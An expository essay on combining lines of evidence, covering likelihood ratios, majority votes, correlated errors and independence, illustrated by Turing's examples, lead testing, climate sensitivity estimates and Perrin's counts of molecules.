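A broken derivation only leaves a result unproved, but a faulty measurement can support the wrong answer. The useful quantity for such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a test is positive for 80 per cent of true hypotheses and 20 per cent of false ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4.

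Turing (2015) explained how to use likelihood ratios in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which he wrote during the Second World War but which became public only decades later. The investigator multiplies the odds of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio. If there are several lines of evidence, the investigator can multiply by each ratio in turn, provided that the lines are conditionally independent, that is, independent for someone who already knows whether the hypothesis is true.

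Turing gave the example of a man who may have died of heart failure, using statistics that he admitted were probably inaccurate. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing gave these facts likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10, which multiply to 64, so the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

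Three lines that each have a ratio of 4 also multiply to 64. If the hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 10, they raise it to 6.4 to 1:

| Lines with a ratio of 4 | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 102.4 to 1 | 99% |

Each line has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it multiplies the odds by 4, but how much it raises the probability depends on how probable the investigator already thought the hypothesis was. The third line raises the probability by 25 percentage points and the fifth by fewer than three. Turing preferred to work with logarithms, so that he could add up the evidence. In his unit, the deciban, each line adds about 6 decibans wherever it comes in the sequence.

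A few strong lines of evidence can overcome very long odds. Turing imagined three coded messages that all had V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guessed that the chance of a rule requiring those letters was 1 in 5,000,000. Two random letters would be V and G once in 676 times, so each message multiplied the odds by 676. Two messages would have left the odds at about 11 to 1 against the rule, and the third made them about 60 to 1 in favour.

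Turing then warned that this argument was "to some extent fallacious", because it allowed only two possibilities, that the rule held or that the letters were random. The cipher might, for instance, replace each letter with another, and VG might stand for a common pair such as TH. In that case the messages would be more likely to agree even without the rule, and multiplying by 676 three times would exaggerate the evidence.

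### Majority votes

Lines of evidence do not always agree. If each line errs 20 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, a line in favour multiplies the odds by 4 and a line against divides them by 4, so only the difference between the number of lines for and against matters. An investigator who starts from even odds should therefore accept the answer that most lines support. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors in this situation. If the lines differ in reliability, the more reliable ones should count for more. A line that errs 5 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 19, which outweighs two opposing lines that together divide them by 16.

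The mathematician John von Neumann used majority votes to design reliable computers from unreliable parts. In the method that von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that appeared in print in 1956, described first, three copies of a machine process the same input, and a further component passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy errs with probability q, exactly two err with probability 3q²(1 − q) and all three with probability q³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

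3q² − 2q³.

An error rate of 20 per cent falls to 10.4 per cent, and one of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent.

The component that counts the votes can also fail, and copying the machines doesn't prevent that. Von Neumann proposed sending every signal along a large bundle of lines and reading it as a "yes" if at least 93 per cent of them were active. He calculated that if components failed 0.5 per cent of the time, the risk of a malfunction would fall from about 3 per cent with 1,000 lines to a few in a million with 5,000.

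This fall is roughly exponential, meaning that adding the same number of lines divides the risk by about the same factor each time. A majority of 11 lines is wrong only if at least six are. If each line is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time with 11 lines and about 0.1 per cent with 21.

There are 2^n possible patterns of right and wrong answers among n lines of evidence. If each line errs 20 per cent of the time, any one pattern in which at least half the lines are wrong has a probability of at most (√(0.2 × 0.8))^n, or 0.4^n. The majority's error rate therefore cannot exceed 2^n × 0.4^n = 0.8^n, and ten further lines reduce this limit by a factor of about nine. The same calculation works for any error rate below 50 per cent, but above that, adding lines makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

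A narrow majority can be unreliable even when majorities in general are rarely wrong. When 11 such lines split six to five, the odds that the majority is right are only 4 to 1, the same as for a single line, so the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time. When all 11 agree, the odds are about 4 million to 1. The margin matters as much as the number of lines. Both calculations assume that the lines err independently.

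Von Neumann knew how much depended on this assumption. When one line in his machine split into three, all three carried the same error, so he designed the machine to shuffle the lines before the next vote. He warned that without the shuffling, errors might grow instead of cancelling. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a component always fails at the same rate, whatever its inputs and history.

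### When lines fail together

Suppose now that a shared error makes all 11 lines wrong together 5 per cent of the time. Each line still errs 20 per cent of the time overall. In the other 95 per cent of cases, the lines err independently at a rate of 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8 per cent, and a majority of them errs about 0.35 per cent of the time. The majority's total error rate is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0035 = 0.053, or 5.3 per cent.

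This is more than four times the rate for independent lines, although someone who tested the lines one at a time would notice no difference. More lines can remove only the 0.3 percentage points that come from separate errors:

| Number of lines | Majority's error rate, independent lines | Majority's error rate, with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.9% |
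| 11 | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With three lines of evidence, the shared error hardly matters because separate errors are still much more common, but with 21 lines the shared error causes nearly all the mistakes. An investigator who already has many lines therefore gains more by looking for a flaw they share than by collecting another line of the same kind.

A shared error also limits how far likelihood ratios can raise the odds. Suppose that if a hypothesis is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that a common flaw would make every line of evidence support it anyway. Unanimous support then has a probability of at least 5 per cent if the hypothesis is false and at most 100 per cent if it is true, so its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. If the hypothesis started at odds of 1 to 10, unanimous support can raise them to at most 2 to 1, however many lines there are. Ten conditionally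 independent lines, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have raised them to about 100,000 to 1.

The flaw can also lie outside the instruments. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews research on Condorcet's jury theorem. According to this eighteenth-century result, if independent voters are each right more often than not, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. One study the paper describes found that a single influential source, such as an opinion leader, can limit the accuracy of a group of any size. If everyone follows the leader, the majority is right only as often as the leader is.

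### How many independent lines is a set worth?

Some shared errors affect only some of the lines. Two laboratories may use the same supplier, or two surveys may miss some of the same people, so their errors are correlated but not identical. The correlation r is 0 when the errors don't tend to rise and fall together, and 1 when they always do so in exact proportion.

The simplest case is an average of n measurements. Suppose that each has an error with variance σ², the average squared size of the error, and that every pair of errors has correlation r. To find the variance of their sum, one adds n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

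σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

An average of k independent measurements has a variance of σ²/k. The two averages are equally precise when

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This formula gives the effective number of lines, and it is the one that reduced 61 climate models to the equivalent of just under four independent ones at a correlation of 0.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived it in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for experts whose errors are correlated.

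As n grows, k approaches 1/r. A correlation of 0.01 makes little difference to ten lines, which are worth about 9.2 independent ones. But 100 lines are worth only about 50, 1,000 are worth about 91, and no number of lines is worth more than 100. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applies this limit to majority votes in prover-estimator debate.

The formula requires the correlation between forecasters' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their forecasts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. With r = 0.60, the formula would make the 13 people equivalent to only 1.6 independent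 forecasters. But good forecasts also resemble each other because they follow the true figure, so the correlation between the errors may be lower.

The formula also shows why a less accurate source can be the better one to add. Suppose a scientist has one measurement whose error has a variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate measurement whose error has a correlation of 0.8 with the first reduces the variance only to 0.9. Averaging it instead with an uncorrelated measurement that has twice the variance reduces it to 0.75. According to Broomell and Budescu, the psychologist Robin Hogarth concluded something similar about experts in 1978, that adding people who lower the group's average correlation is better than simply adding the most accurate individuals.

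For majority votes, the effective number is only a rough guide. As Braha and de Aguiar report, the economist Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between voters can have very different majorities. In the example of 11 lines with a 5 per cent shared error, the correlation between any two lines' errors is about 0.21. Here are three ways in which lines could each err 20 per cent of the time overall and still have that correlation:

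| How the errors occur | Majority's error rate with very many lines |
|---|---|
| In 5% of cases all the lines err, and in the rest each errs 16% of the time | 5% |
| In half of cases each line errs 38% of the time, and in the other half 2% of the time | Almost 0% |
| In about 27% of cases each line errs slightly more than half the time, and in the rest about 9% of the time | About 27% |

In the second pattern, the lines often become less reliable in the same cases, but most of them are still right, so the majority gives the correct answer if there are enough lines. In the third, most of the lines are wrong in the difficult cases, and adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong in those cases. An investigator who knows the correlation therefore still needs to know whether most of the lines would fail in some circumstances, and how often those circumstances occur.

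Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimated this remaining error for language models. They measured how often pairs of models from different developers' families made the same mistakes. They then calculated that a very large committee of models, each right 80 per cent of the time, would still have between 21 and 90 per cent of a single model's error, depending on the correlation.

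## What kind of independence is needed, and can anyone recognise it?

Suppose a householder tests the tap water for lead with two kits. Each kit is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is lead, and the chance of lead before testing is 50 per cent. Both results are positive. How strongly they suggest that there is lead depends on whether the kits are independent, and philosophers have used "independent" in at least four ways.

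### Four kinds of independence

Two results are unconditionally independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. If E₁ and E₂ are positive results from the two kits, this means that

P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) × P(E₂).

Good tests of the same thing do not meet this condition. Before either kit is used, each has a 50 per cent chance of giving a positive result. Once the first result is positive, the chance of lead is 90 per cent, so the chance that the second will be positive rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. The kits tend to agree because both respond to lead. When their errors are unrelated, their results can be unconditionally independent only if at least one kit is worthless.

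Conditional independence sets aside the agreement that comes from the truth itself. It requires two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(E₁ and E₂ | lead) = P(E₁ | lead) × P(E₂ | lead)

P(E₁ and E₂ | no lead) = P(E₁ | no lead) × P(E₂ | no lead).

If both hold, each positive result multiplies the odds of lead by 9 (0.9/0.1), and two positive results raise its probability from 50 to about 99 per cent.

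The second equation is often harder to satisfy, because water without lead may contain something else that affects both kits. Suppose that copper triggers both kits, that 10 per cent of lead-free samples contain copper, and that nothing else causes false positives. Each kit is still right 90 per cent of the time. But when there is no lead, both kits are now positive 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. When there is lead, both are positive 81 per cent of the time, so two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 8.1, lower than the 9 for a single positive. The second positive result slightly lowers the probability of lead, from 90 to 89 per cent, because copper would guarantee that result, while lead would produce it only 90 per cent of the time.

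Wimsatt proposed a third notion, independence of reliability, which Schupbach examines along with the others in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. Two kits are independent in this sense if learning that one is unreliable does not change the chance that the other is. Kits from the same overheated shipment are not independent, because heat that ruined one probably ruined both. Whether the kits in the copper example are independent depends on what "unreliable" means. Neither kit is defective, but if a kit counts as unreliable whenever it would mislead the householder about this sample, copper makes both unreliable.

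The philosopher Branden Fitelson proposed a fourth notion, confirmational independence. Two results are confirmationally independent if each supports the hypothesis just as strongly whether or not the investigator already knows the other. In the original example, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9 whether it comes first or second. In the copper example, the first positive result multiplies them by 9 and the second by 0.9. Conditional independence is enough for confirmational independence if the investigator measures support by the likelihood ratio, but not if the investigator measures it in percentage points. Even with independent kits, the first positive result adds 40 points and the second only about 9. Schupbach reports that Lloyd used Fitelson's notion in her account of why agreement supports climate models.

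### When repeating a test beats adding a new one

Most scientists would expect two different kits to give better evidence than one kit used twice. Philosophers call the general claim the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) showed that the thesis can fail when the investigator does not know whether the instruments work.

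In their model, a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive result at random with probability a, regardless of the truth. Before testing, each instrument has a probability r of being reliable. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) simplifies the model by having the instrument test the hypothesis directly.

Suppose that r and a are both 0.2, so the householder thinks a kit probably doesn't work and, if it doesn't, will usually give a negative result. If there is lead, a kit gives a positive result with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. If there is no lead, only an unreliable kit can give a positive result, and the probability is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. One positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Positive results from two separate kits have a ratio of 2.25², or about 5.1, which raises the probability of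 lead from 50 to 84 per cent.

Now suppose the householder uses one kit twice. If there is lead, the probability of two positive results is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232. If there is none, it is 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032. The likelihood ratio is 7.25, and the probability of lead rises to 88 per cent. Repeating the test has provided more support than using a second kit.

This happens because the repeated results are also evidence about the kit. An unreliable kit would give two positive results in a row only 4 per cent of the time, so after seeing two, the householder should think that the kit is reliable with a probability of 76 per cent. After one positive result from each of two kits, the probability that at least one of them is reliable is only 67 per cent. In this model, separate instruments do better only if

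(1 − a)(1 − r) < 0.5.

Here the left side is 0.64. If r and a were both 0.5, it would be 0.25, and two kits would do better than one.

Claveau objected that unreliable instruments in science seldom behave like coin tosses. If an economist calculates the same correlation twice from the same data, the two answers will match even if the data have nothing to do with the question. A flawed experiment usually has a systematic bias, which pushes the result the same way every time. Claveau therefore divided unreliable instruments into those that always give a positive result and those that always give a negative one, with a now the probability that an unreliable instrument is of the positive kind. A second positive result from the same instrument then adds nothing, because it was certain to match the first. These are the resulting probabilities of lead, starting from 50 per cent:

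| Evidence | r and a both 0.2 | r and a both 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 69% | 75% |
| One from each of two kits | 84% | 90% |
| Two from one kit, if unreliable kits are random | 88% | 83% |
| Two from one kit, if unreliable kits are biased | 69% | 75% |

When instruments are biased, two independent ones always do better than one used twice. Claveau's example was the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Running the same equipment again would have persuaded few physicists, because most suspected it had a hidden bias. Another experiment, ICARUS, used a different detector but the same neutrino beam, so its measurement was only partly independent of OPERA's. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector, which ICARUS did not share.

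Claveau also tried to model partial independence, using a number d that runs from 0 (fully shared reliability) to 1 (full independence). In this model, more independence sometimes gave less support, but only if each source had less than about an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that the counter-examples disappear with a more natural measure. A short calculation supports the first charge. Suppose a source has a 1 per cent chance of being reliable, a 59 per cent chance of a positive bias and a 40 per cent chance of a negative one, and d is 0.5. Claveau's formulas give a negative probability, about −0.06 per cent, that the first source is reliable and the second has a positive bias.

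Another group of counter-examples survives Landes's objection because it does not use this measure. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider evidence that varies because it concerns different consequences of a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is now that an old pipe is releasing lead into a building's water, and the householder can test the kitchen tap or the bathroom tap. Each tap has a 33 per cent chance of showing lead if the pipe is releasing it, and a 1 per cent chance if it is not. The kit is 75 per cent likely to be reliable, and if it is unreliable, it has a 33 per cent chance of always giving a positive result.

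One positive result from the kitchen raises the probability that the pipe is to blame from 50 to 79 per cent. If the same kit also gives a positive result in the bathroom, the probability falls to 67 per cent. Lead seldom reaches both taps even when the pipe is releasing it, so a kit that always gives a positive result becomes the better explanation. Repeating the kitchen test instead would have left the probability at 79 per cent. Testing different consequences can also give weaker support when the two kits are independent. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, with less reliable instruments, positive results from two kits raise the probability to 85 per cent if both test the same consequence, but only to 79 per cent if they test different ones.

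Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". That seems fair, although their exceptions depend on consequences that often fail to appear even when the hypothesis is true. The models also show that repeating a test can expose an instrument that gives random results, but only a different instrument can expose a constant bias.

### Ruling out rival explanations

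Schupbach thinks none of the four kinds of independence describes what scientists look for when they vary their methods. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving about in water. He first suspected that the motion was peculiar to this pollen, which is unusually large and cylindrical, but pollen from other plants moved too. The motion might still have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter. Brown powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and found that their particles also moved. Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting, and the motion continued. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin concluded from these results that the motion came from inside the liquid, as Albert Einstein's molecular explanation implied.

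Brown's experiments were far from independent. He suspended the particles in much the same way each time, so a fault in his method could have misled him in all of them. They were not conditionally independent either. If the liquid did not cause the motion, a vital force might have, and then motion in one kind of pollen would have made motion in another more likely. The mineral experiment was still the one Brown needed, because it could distinguish these two explanations.

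Schupbach's account, which Winsberg applied to climate models, gives a test for whether a new line of evidence can rule out a rival. The favoured hypothesis should strongly explain getting the same result by the new method, and the rival should strongly explain not getting it. Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains an observation e with the formula

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)],

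which runs from −1 to 1. For lead and a positive result from one of the original kits, it is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. Schupbach requires a value close to 1 for the new result, given the earlier ones.

If the hypotheses exclude each other, ruling out a rival supports the favoured one more when the rival was more plausible. Suppose that after the pollen experiments someone gives molecular motion a probability of 30 per cent, a vital force 50 per cent and all other explanations 20 per cent. The mineral particles move, which rules out the vital force. If the other explanations predicted this as firmly as molecular motion did, the probability of molecular motion rises to 30/(30 + 20), or 60 per cent. If the vital force had started at 5 per cent and the other explanations at 65 per cent, it would have risen only to about 32 per cent.

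The account also explains which test the householder should do next. If two kits that react to copper have both given positive results, a third of the same kind is nearly useless, because a positive result would lower the probability of lead from 89 to 88 per cent. A positive result from a different method that is also right 90 per cent of the time, but whose errors don't depend on copper, would raise the probability to almost 99 per cent.

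Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, argues that the variety-of-evidence thesis fails even when variety is defined by the elimination of rivals. For many such definitions, Landes shows how to construct cases in which the less varied evidence gives more support. This limits what a defender of Schupbach can claim, but Schupbach's calculation shows only that a hypothesis gains support when a particular rival is eliminated, which can be true even if more varied evidence is not always better. A more serious limitation is that scientists can design an experiment only against rivals they have thought of. In the example above, 20 per cent of the probability belonged to "all other explanations", and the mineral experiment did little to test them.

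### Different equipment and shared causes

Scientists and philosophers often treat results as independent when they come from physically different methods, such as one that uses light and one that uses electrons, or from methods that rely on different theories. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence. Ontic independence is easier to check than a probability, but they show that it doesn't imply conditional independence or guarantee that a second line of evidence will help.

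They imagine a detective who finds a blond hair and a drop of type A blood, both from the murderer. Half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of these, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent for each among the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33 per cent. This happens because the two features are not independent among the suspects, even though the hair test and the blood test share no equipment or theory.

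Conditional independence would prevent this. Stegenga and Menon prove that if two results each support a hypothesis and satisfy both equations, the results together support it more strongly than either does alone. They think this is less than many philosophers have claimed, because the increase in probability may still be far too small to justify belief. They also doubt that experimenters can often know that the equations hold. They therefore agree with Schupbach on much, though they defend conditional independence as a good definition of one kind of independence. Investigators can safely multiply likelihood ratios when conditional independence holds, and they can use Schupbach's account to help choose the next experiment.

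Jaakko Kuorikoski and Caterina Marchionni offered a more practical criterion in their 2016 paper *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*. They describe triangulation as causal reasoning from data back to the phenomenon that produced them, so a second procedure helps if it avoids the first one's likely errors. Their main case is the debate over whether people have social preferences, meaning they care about what happens to others as well as themselves. For example, people might share money in a laboratory game because they know an experimenter is watching. A record of anonymous gifts would be a better check for this error than a second game in the same laboratory, where people would still know they were being watched.

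On this view, two separate tests of the murderer's hair colour would be a case of triangulation, but the hair and the blood in La Jolla would not, because they are measurements of different things. Scientists can apply the criterion without knowing exact probabilities, by listing the errors that could plausibly affect each procedure and checking for overlaps.

To make such a list, scientists need to know how the evidence was produced. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. According to Stegenga and Menon, they had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its reaction to various enzymes. But all six analyses started from the same method of isolating and purifying the substance. Critics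 said that up to 5 per cent protein could have remained undetected, and that this protein might have been responsible. Biologists later accepted that the substance was DNA, but because of the shared step, the six results supported that conclusion much less strongly than six independent ones would have. A reader could see this only from the description of how the team had prepared its samples.

### The 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity

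Climate scientists had to make this kind of judgement when they estimated climate sensitivity. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, much the same as an American report gave in 1979. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, which combined three main lines of evidence.

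One line of evidence came from the physical processes that amplify or reduce warming, such as changes in water vapour and clouds. Sherwood and colleagues estimated that doubling carbon dioxide initially traps about 4 watts per square metre, and that the Earth gives off about 1.3 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. It must therefore warm by about 4/1.3, or 3.1 °C, to restore the balance. If clouds reduced the extra heat loss to 0.9 watts per degree, the warming would be 4.4 °C. The second line came from the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the third from ancient climates, especially the last ice age and warm periods millions of years ago.

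The likely sources of error in these lines of evidence mostly differ. Estimates from physical processes depend heavily on clouds. Estimates from recent warming depend on how much sunlight air pollution has reflected, which is uncertain because nobody measured it in the nineteenth century. Estimates from ancient climates depend on chemical traces and other indirect signs of temperature. But all three use an estimate of the heat that carbon dioxide traps, and scientists rely partly on climate models to interpret them. Sherwood and colleagues judged the lines to be largely independent and multiplied their likelihoods, much as Turing multiplied likelihood ratios.

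The result was a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Sherwood and colleagues then varied their assumptions, including the probabilities they started from, and recalculated the result without some of the evidence. Across these tests the 66 per cent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C, and the 90 per cent range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. Leaving out a line of evidence is a useful test of dependence because it treats that line as if it only repeated the others, but it cannot reveal an error that affects all the lines, such as a wrong figure for the heat that carbon dioxide traps.

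The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on this work in 2021, when it narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. In 2022 the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis used the same equations with a different statistical method, a corrected calculation and several new input values, and got a 66 per cent range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C. This barely overlaps with the 2020 range, although Lewis also combined several lines of evidence. Agreement among the lines of evidence had not settled which data and methods to use within each one.

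A further revision dealt with an error shared by two of the lines, which arises because how strongly the planet responds to a change in temperature depends partly on where the change happens. Sherwood and colleagues had corrected for this in the recent record, which would otherwise have made the climate look less sensitive than it is. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues applied a similar correction to the last ice age. They found that the ice sheets had concentrated the cooling where it was amplified more strongly, which had made the climate look too sensitive. After this correction, the combined 66 per cent range was 2.4 to 3.5 °C, with a best estimate of 2.9 °C. Left uncorrected, the two errors would have pushed the lines in opposite directions, so they could not have produced a false agreement. But both corrections rely on climate models, so a flaw in those models could now affect both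 lines.

A judge can't tell from the three estimates alone whether a shared error explains their agreement. The judge also needs to know which samples, instruments, data and models each line of evidence used, what corrections the researchers made and where those corrections came from, whether one team knew another's answer before finishing its own analysis, and whether anyone left out results that disagreed. The same difficulty arises in AI debate, where the 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper relied on an independence condition that nobody could verify.

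Sometimes a judge can check independence directly, by trying the methods on cases with known answers. A laboratory could test both lead kits on a hundred samples of known content, some containing copper, and see whether the kits make the same mistakes. Climate scientists cannot do this for the Earth's sensitivity, because there is only one Earth and its sensitivity is unknown. They can test parts of each method, for instance by checking whether it recovers the known sensitivity of a simulated climate, but for the rest they have to rely on what they know about how each line of evidence could go wrong.

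## Does agreement between different experiments show that a finding is real?

Around 1900, nobody had ever seen a molecule, so physicists could not test a method of counting molecules on a sample where they already knew the number. Some scientists doubted that molecules existed. Those who believed in them wanted to know Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

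### How Perrin counted molecules

Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion spreads them upwards. The French physicist Jean Perrin reasoned that tiny grains in water should thin out in the same way if water molecules keep hitting them. He made an emulsion of gamboge, a plant resin, used a centrifuge to obtain grains of equal size, and counted them under a microscope at several heights.

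Heavier particles thin out faster with height. At room temperature, a column of pure oxygen would lose half its concentration every 5.4 kilometres. In one of Perrin's emulsions, the concentration roughly halved every 0.03 millimetres, a distance 180 million times shorter. A grain must therefore weigh about 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the water's buoyancy. If a grain weighs 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams in water, based on its size and density, then an oxygen molecule weighs about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

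Perrin also followed single grains as they drifted. Einstein had predicted the average squared distance x² that a grain of radius a moves in one direction in time t:

x² = RTt/(3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and η the viscosity of the water. Perrin could measure everything except N, and so could calculate it.

Other physicists had reached N from quite different phenomena. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the alpha particles that radium emits, and these turn out to be helium atoms. James Dewar had measured the volume of helium that radium gives off, so a simple division gave the number of atoms in that volume. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, put such results in one table, and he published a fuller one in 1913. These are some of the values, in units of 10²³:

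| Phenomenon | 1909 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6 | 6.2 |
| Heights of grains in water | 7.05 | 6.83 |
| Drift of grains | 7.15 | 6.88 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Blue of the sky | 3 to 15 | 6.0 (doubtful) |
| Charged droplets in a gas | 6 to 9 | 6.8 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 | 6.4 |
| Charge of radium's alpha particles | 6.2 | 6.25 |
| Helium from radium | 7.1 | 6.4 |
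| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 | 7.1 |

Perrin thought the agreement more striking because no one using one method could have been influenced, even unconsciously, by the results of another. The helium calculation, for example, came after he had published his own results. He also pointed out that combining two of the equations eliminates N. Anyone can then use the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron to predict how fast grains will spread through water. A person who rejects molecules can check this prediction but has no reason to expect it to succeed.

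The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald long held that the facts of chemistry implied nothing about the underlying nature of matter. According to *Perrin's Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro's Constant'* (2020), Perrin's work on Brownian motion persuaded Ostwald that atoms were real. He announced his change of mind before the 1909 table appeared, citing only the counting of charged particles in gases and the agreement between Brownian motion and molecular theory. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had earlier treated atoms as a convenient hypothesis, said in 1912 that the agreement among entirely different procedures had convinced him.

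### Would the agreement be a coincidence?

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the agreement between Perrin's experiments would be an astonishing coincidence if molecules did not exist. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, discusses Salmon's comparison with witnesses to a crime who all report the same taxi number. If the number has six letters or digits, two people guessing at random will agree about once in 2.2 billion times. So even if none of the witnesses is very reliable, the best explanation of their agreement is that they saw the number.

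A similar calculation applies to Perrin's table. Suppose there were no molecules, and each formula gave a meaningless result that could fall anywhere across ten powers of ten. The 1913 values all lie between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, and a further meaningless result would fall in that range about 1 time in 100. The chance that 12 such results would all do so is about 1 in 10²⁴, if nothing else makes the results agree.

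Some of the experiments did share a possible source of error. The three radium values in the 1909 table are all proportional to Rutherford's count of alpha particles, so a count that was 10 per cent too high would have raised them all by 10 per cent. The values from Brownian motion depended on the size of the grains, which is perhaps why those in the 1913 table are all between 8 and 15 per cent higher than the modern figure, though Perrin had measured the grains' radius in three ways. Such errors could explain why some values agreed to within a few per cent, but not why measurements on the sky, a furnace and a drop of water all gave a number near 10²⁴.

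Nancy Cartwright drew a more limited conclusion from the same case in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). In each experiment, she argued, a physicist infers a cause from its effects, and may get it wrong if the model of the experiment is wrong. If the models were all wrong, their agreement about N would be a coincidence. The agreement is therefore a reason to think that each model is good enough to identify the cause, molecular motion. One can accept this without believing that the theory's fundamental laws are exactly true.

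In *The Perils of Perrin, in the Hands of Philosophers* (2009), Bas van Fraassen replied that both had misunderstood Perrin's achievement. None of these methods measures N unless the physicist already assumes that molecules exist. On his reading, before Perrin's work, opponents of the theory could complain that its most important quantities had no definite values. Perrin showed that experiments could determine those values, and that different experiments gave the same ones. This made the theory a better guide to experiments, but it did not prove that molecules were real.

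Van Fraassen is right that the measurements presuppose the theory, but this does not guarantee that they will agree. A physicist could have assumed the theory and obtained 10²⁰ from the grains and 10²⁵ from the radium. The theory passed a test that it could have failed, and van Fraassen can accept this. He and Salmon still disagree about whether any success with observable things can justify belief in unobservable ones, but that question concerns all of science, not only agreement between experiments.

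In *Seeing Things* (2014), the philosopher Robert Hudson argued that agreement played a smaller part in Perrin's own reasoning, because Perrin trusted his experiment on the heights of grains and used it to judge the other methods. The 1909 paper partly supports this. After listing all the results, Perrin gave 7.05 × 10²³ as the most probable value, which was his result from the heights of grains and not an average of the table. But when he argued that molecules exist, he appealed to the extreme diversity of the phenomena that led to the same result. He seems to have relied on agreement to show that molecules exist, while using his best method to choose the number.

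### One good method or many weak ones?

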